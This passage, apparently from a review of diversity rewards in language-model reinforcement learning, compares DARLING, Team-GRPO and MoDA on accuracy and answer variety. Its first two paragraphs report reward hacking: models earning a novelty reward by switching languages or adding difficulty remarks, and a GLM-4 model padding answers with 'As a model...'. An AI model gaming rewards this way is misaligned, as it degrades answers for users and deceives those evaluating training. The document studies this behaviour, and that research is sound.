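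A policy can earn a diversity reward without offering a new idea. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's semantic classifier with a count of the four-word sequences that appear in no other response. In mathematics training, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on four competitions was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with the classifier. On ordinary requests, the count matched the classifier on quality but produced only 3.59 distinct answers out of 10, compared with 5.49 for the classifier.

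A quality gate reduces this gaming but does not stop it. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality dropped in some runs until the team added a penalty for mixing languages. A 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model learned to open its answers with padding such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalize. Deleting the padding raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below its score of 4.14 before training.

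A diversity reward can also promote worse answers without any gaming. In the four-option test, Team-GRPO chose an option worth 0.2 in 13.5% of its answers and a worthless one in 4%. The algorithm was working correctly, because that distribution gets the highest reward under a bonus of weight 1. With scores of 1.24, 1.20 and 0.40 for the river, the weaver and the clumsy line, the same bonus would give the clumsy line about 6% of the responses. Reducing the weight to 0.1 would remove the clumsy line but widen the river's lead over the weaver to 60% to 40%. A gate avoids this trade-off only if the cut-off falls between the good answers and the bad ones.

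People who ask a question once see only one response, so variety across responses may hurt them without any benefit. In both group sizes, the Team-GRPO model's first response scored lower than the GRPO model's, by 0.53 and 0.37 points on a ten-point scale. When asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, the Team-GRPO model named six different phones in ten attempts. This is reasonable if the phones nearly tie, but if one is clearly best, most users get a worse recommendation.

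Some prompts have only one right answer, such as a question about Albert Einstein's birthday. MoDA handles these by tying variety to the numbered roles, so the model answers in its standard mode when no role is given. On the seven general tests, Qwen3-8B without reasoning gained accuracy in that mode, and adding a role lowered accuracy only slightly (73.2% against 71.6%). The developer must still decide which prompts should get a role, and a reward model's scores don't show whether a question has one good answer or many.
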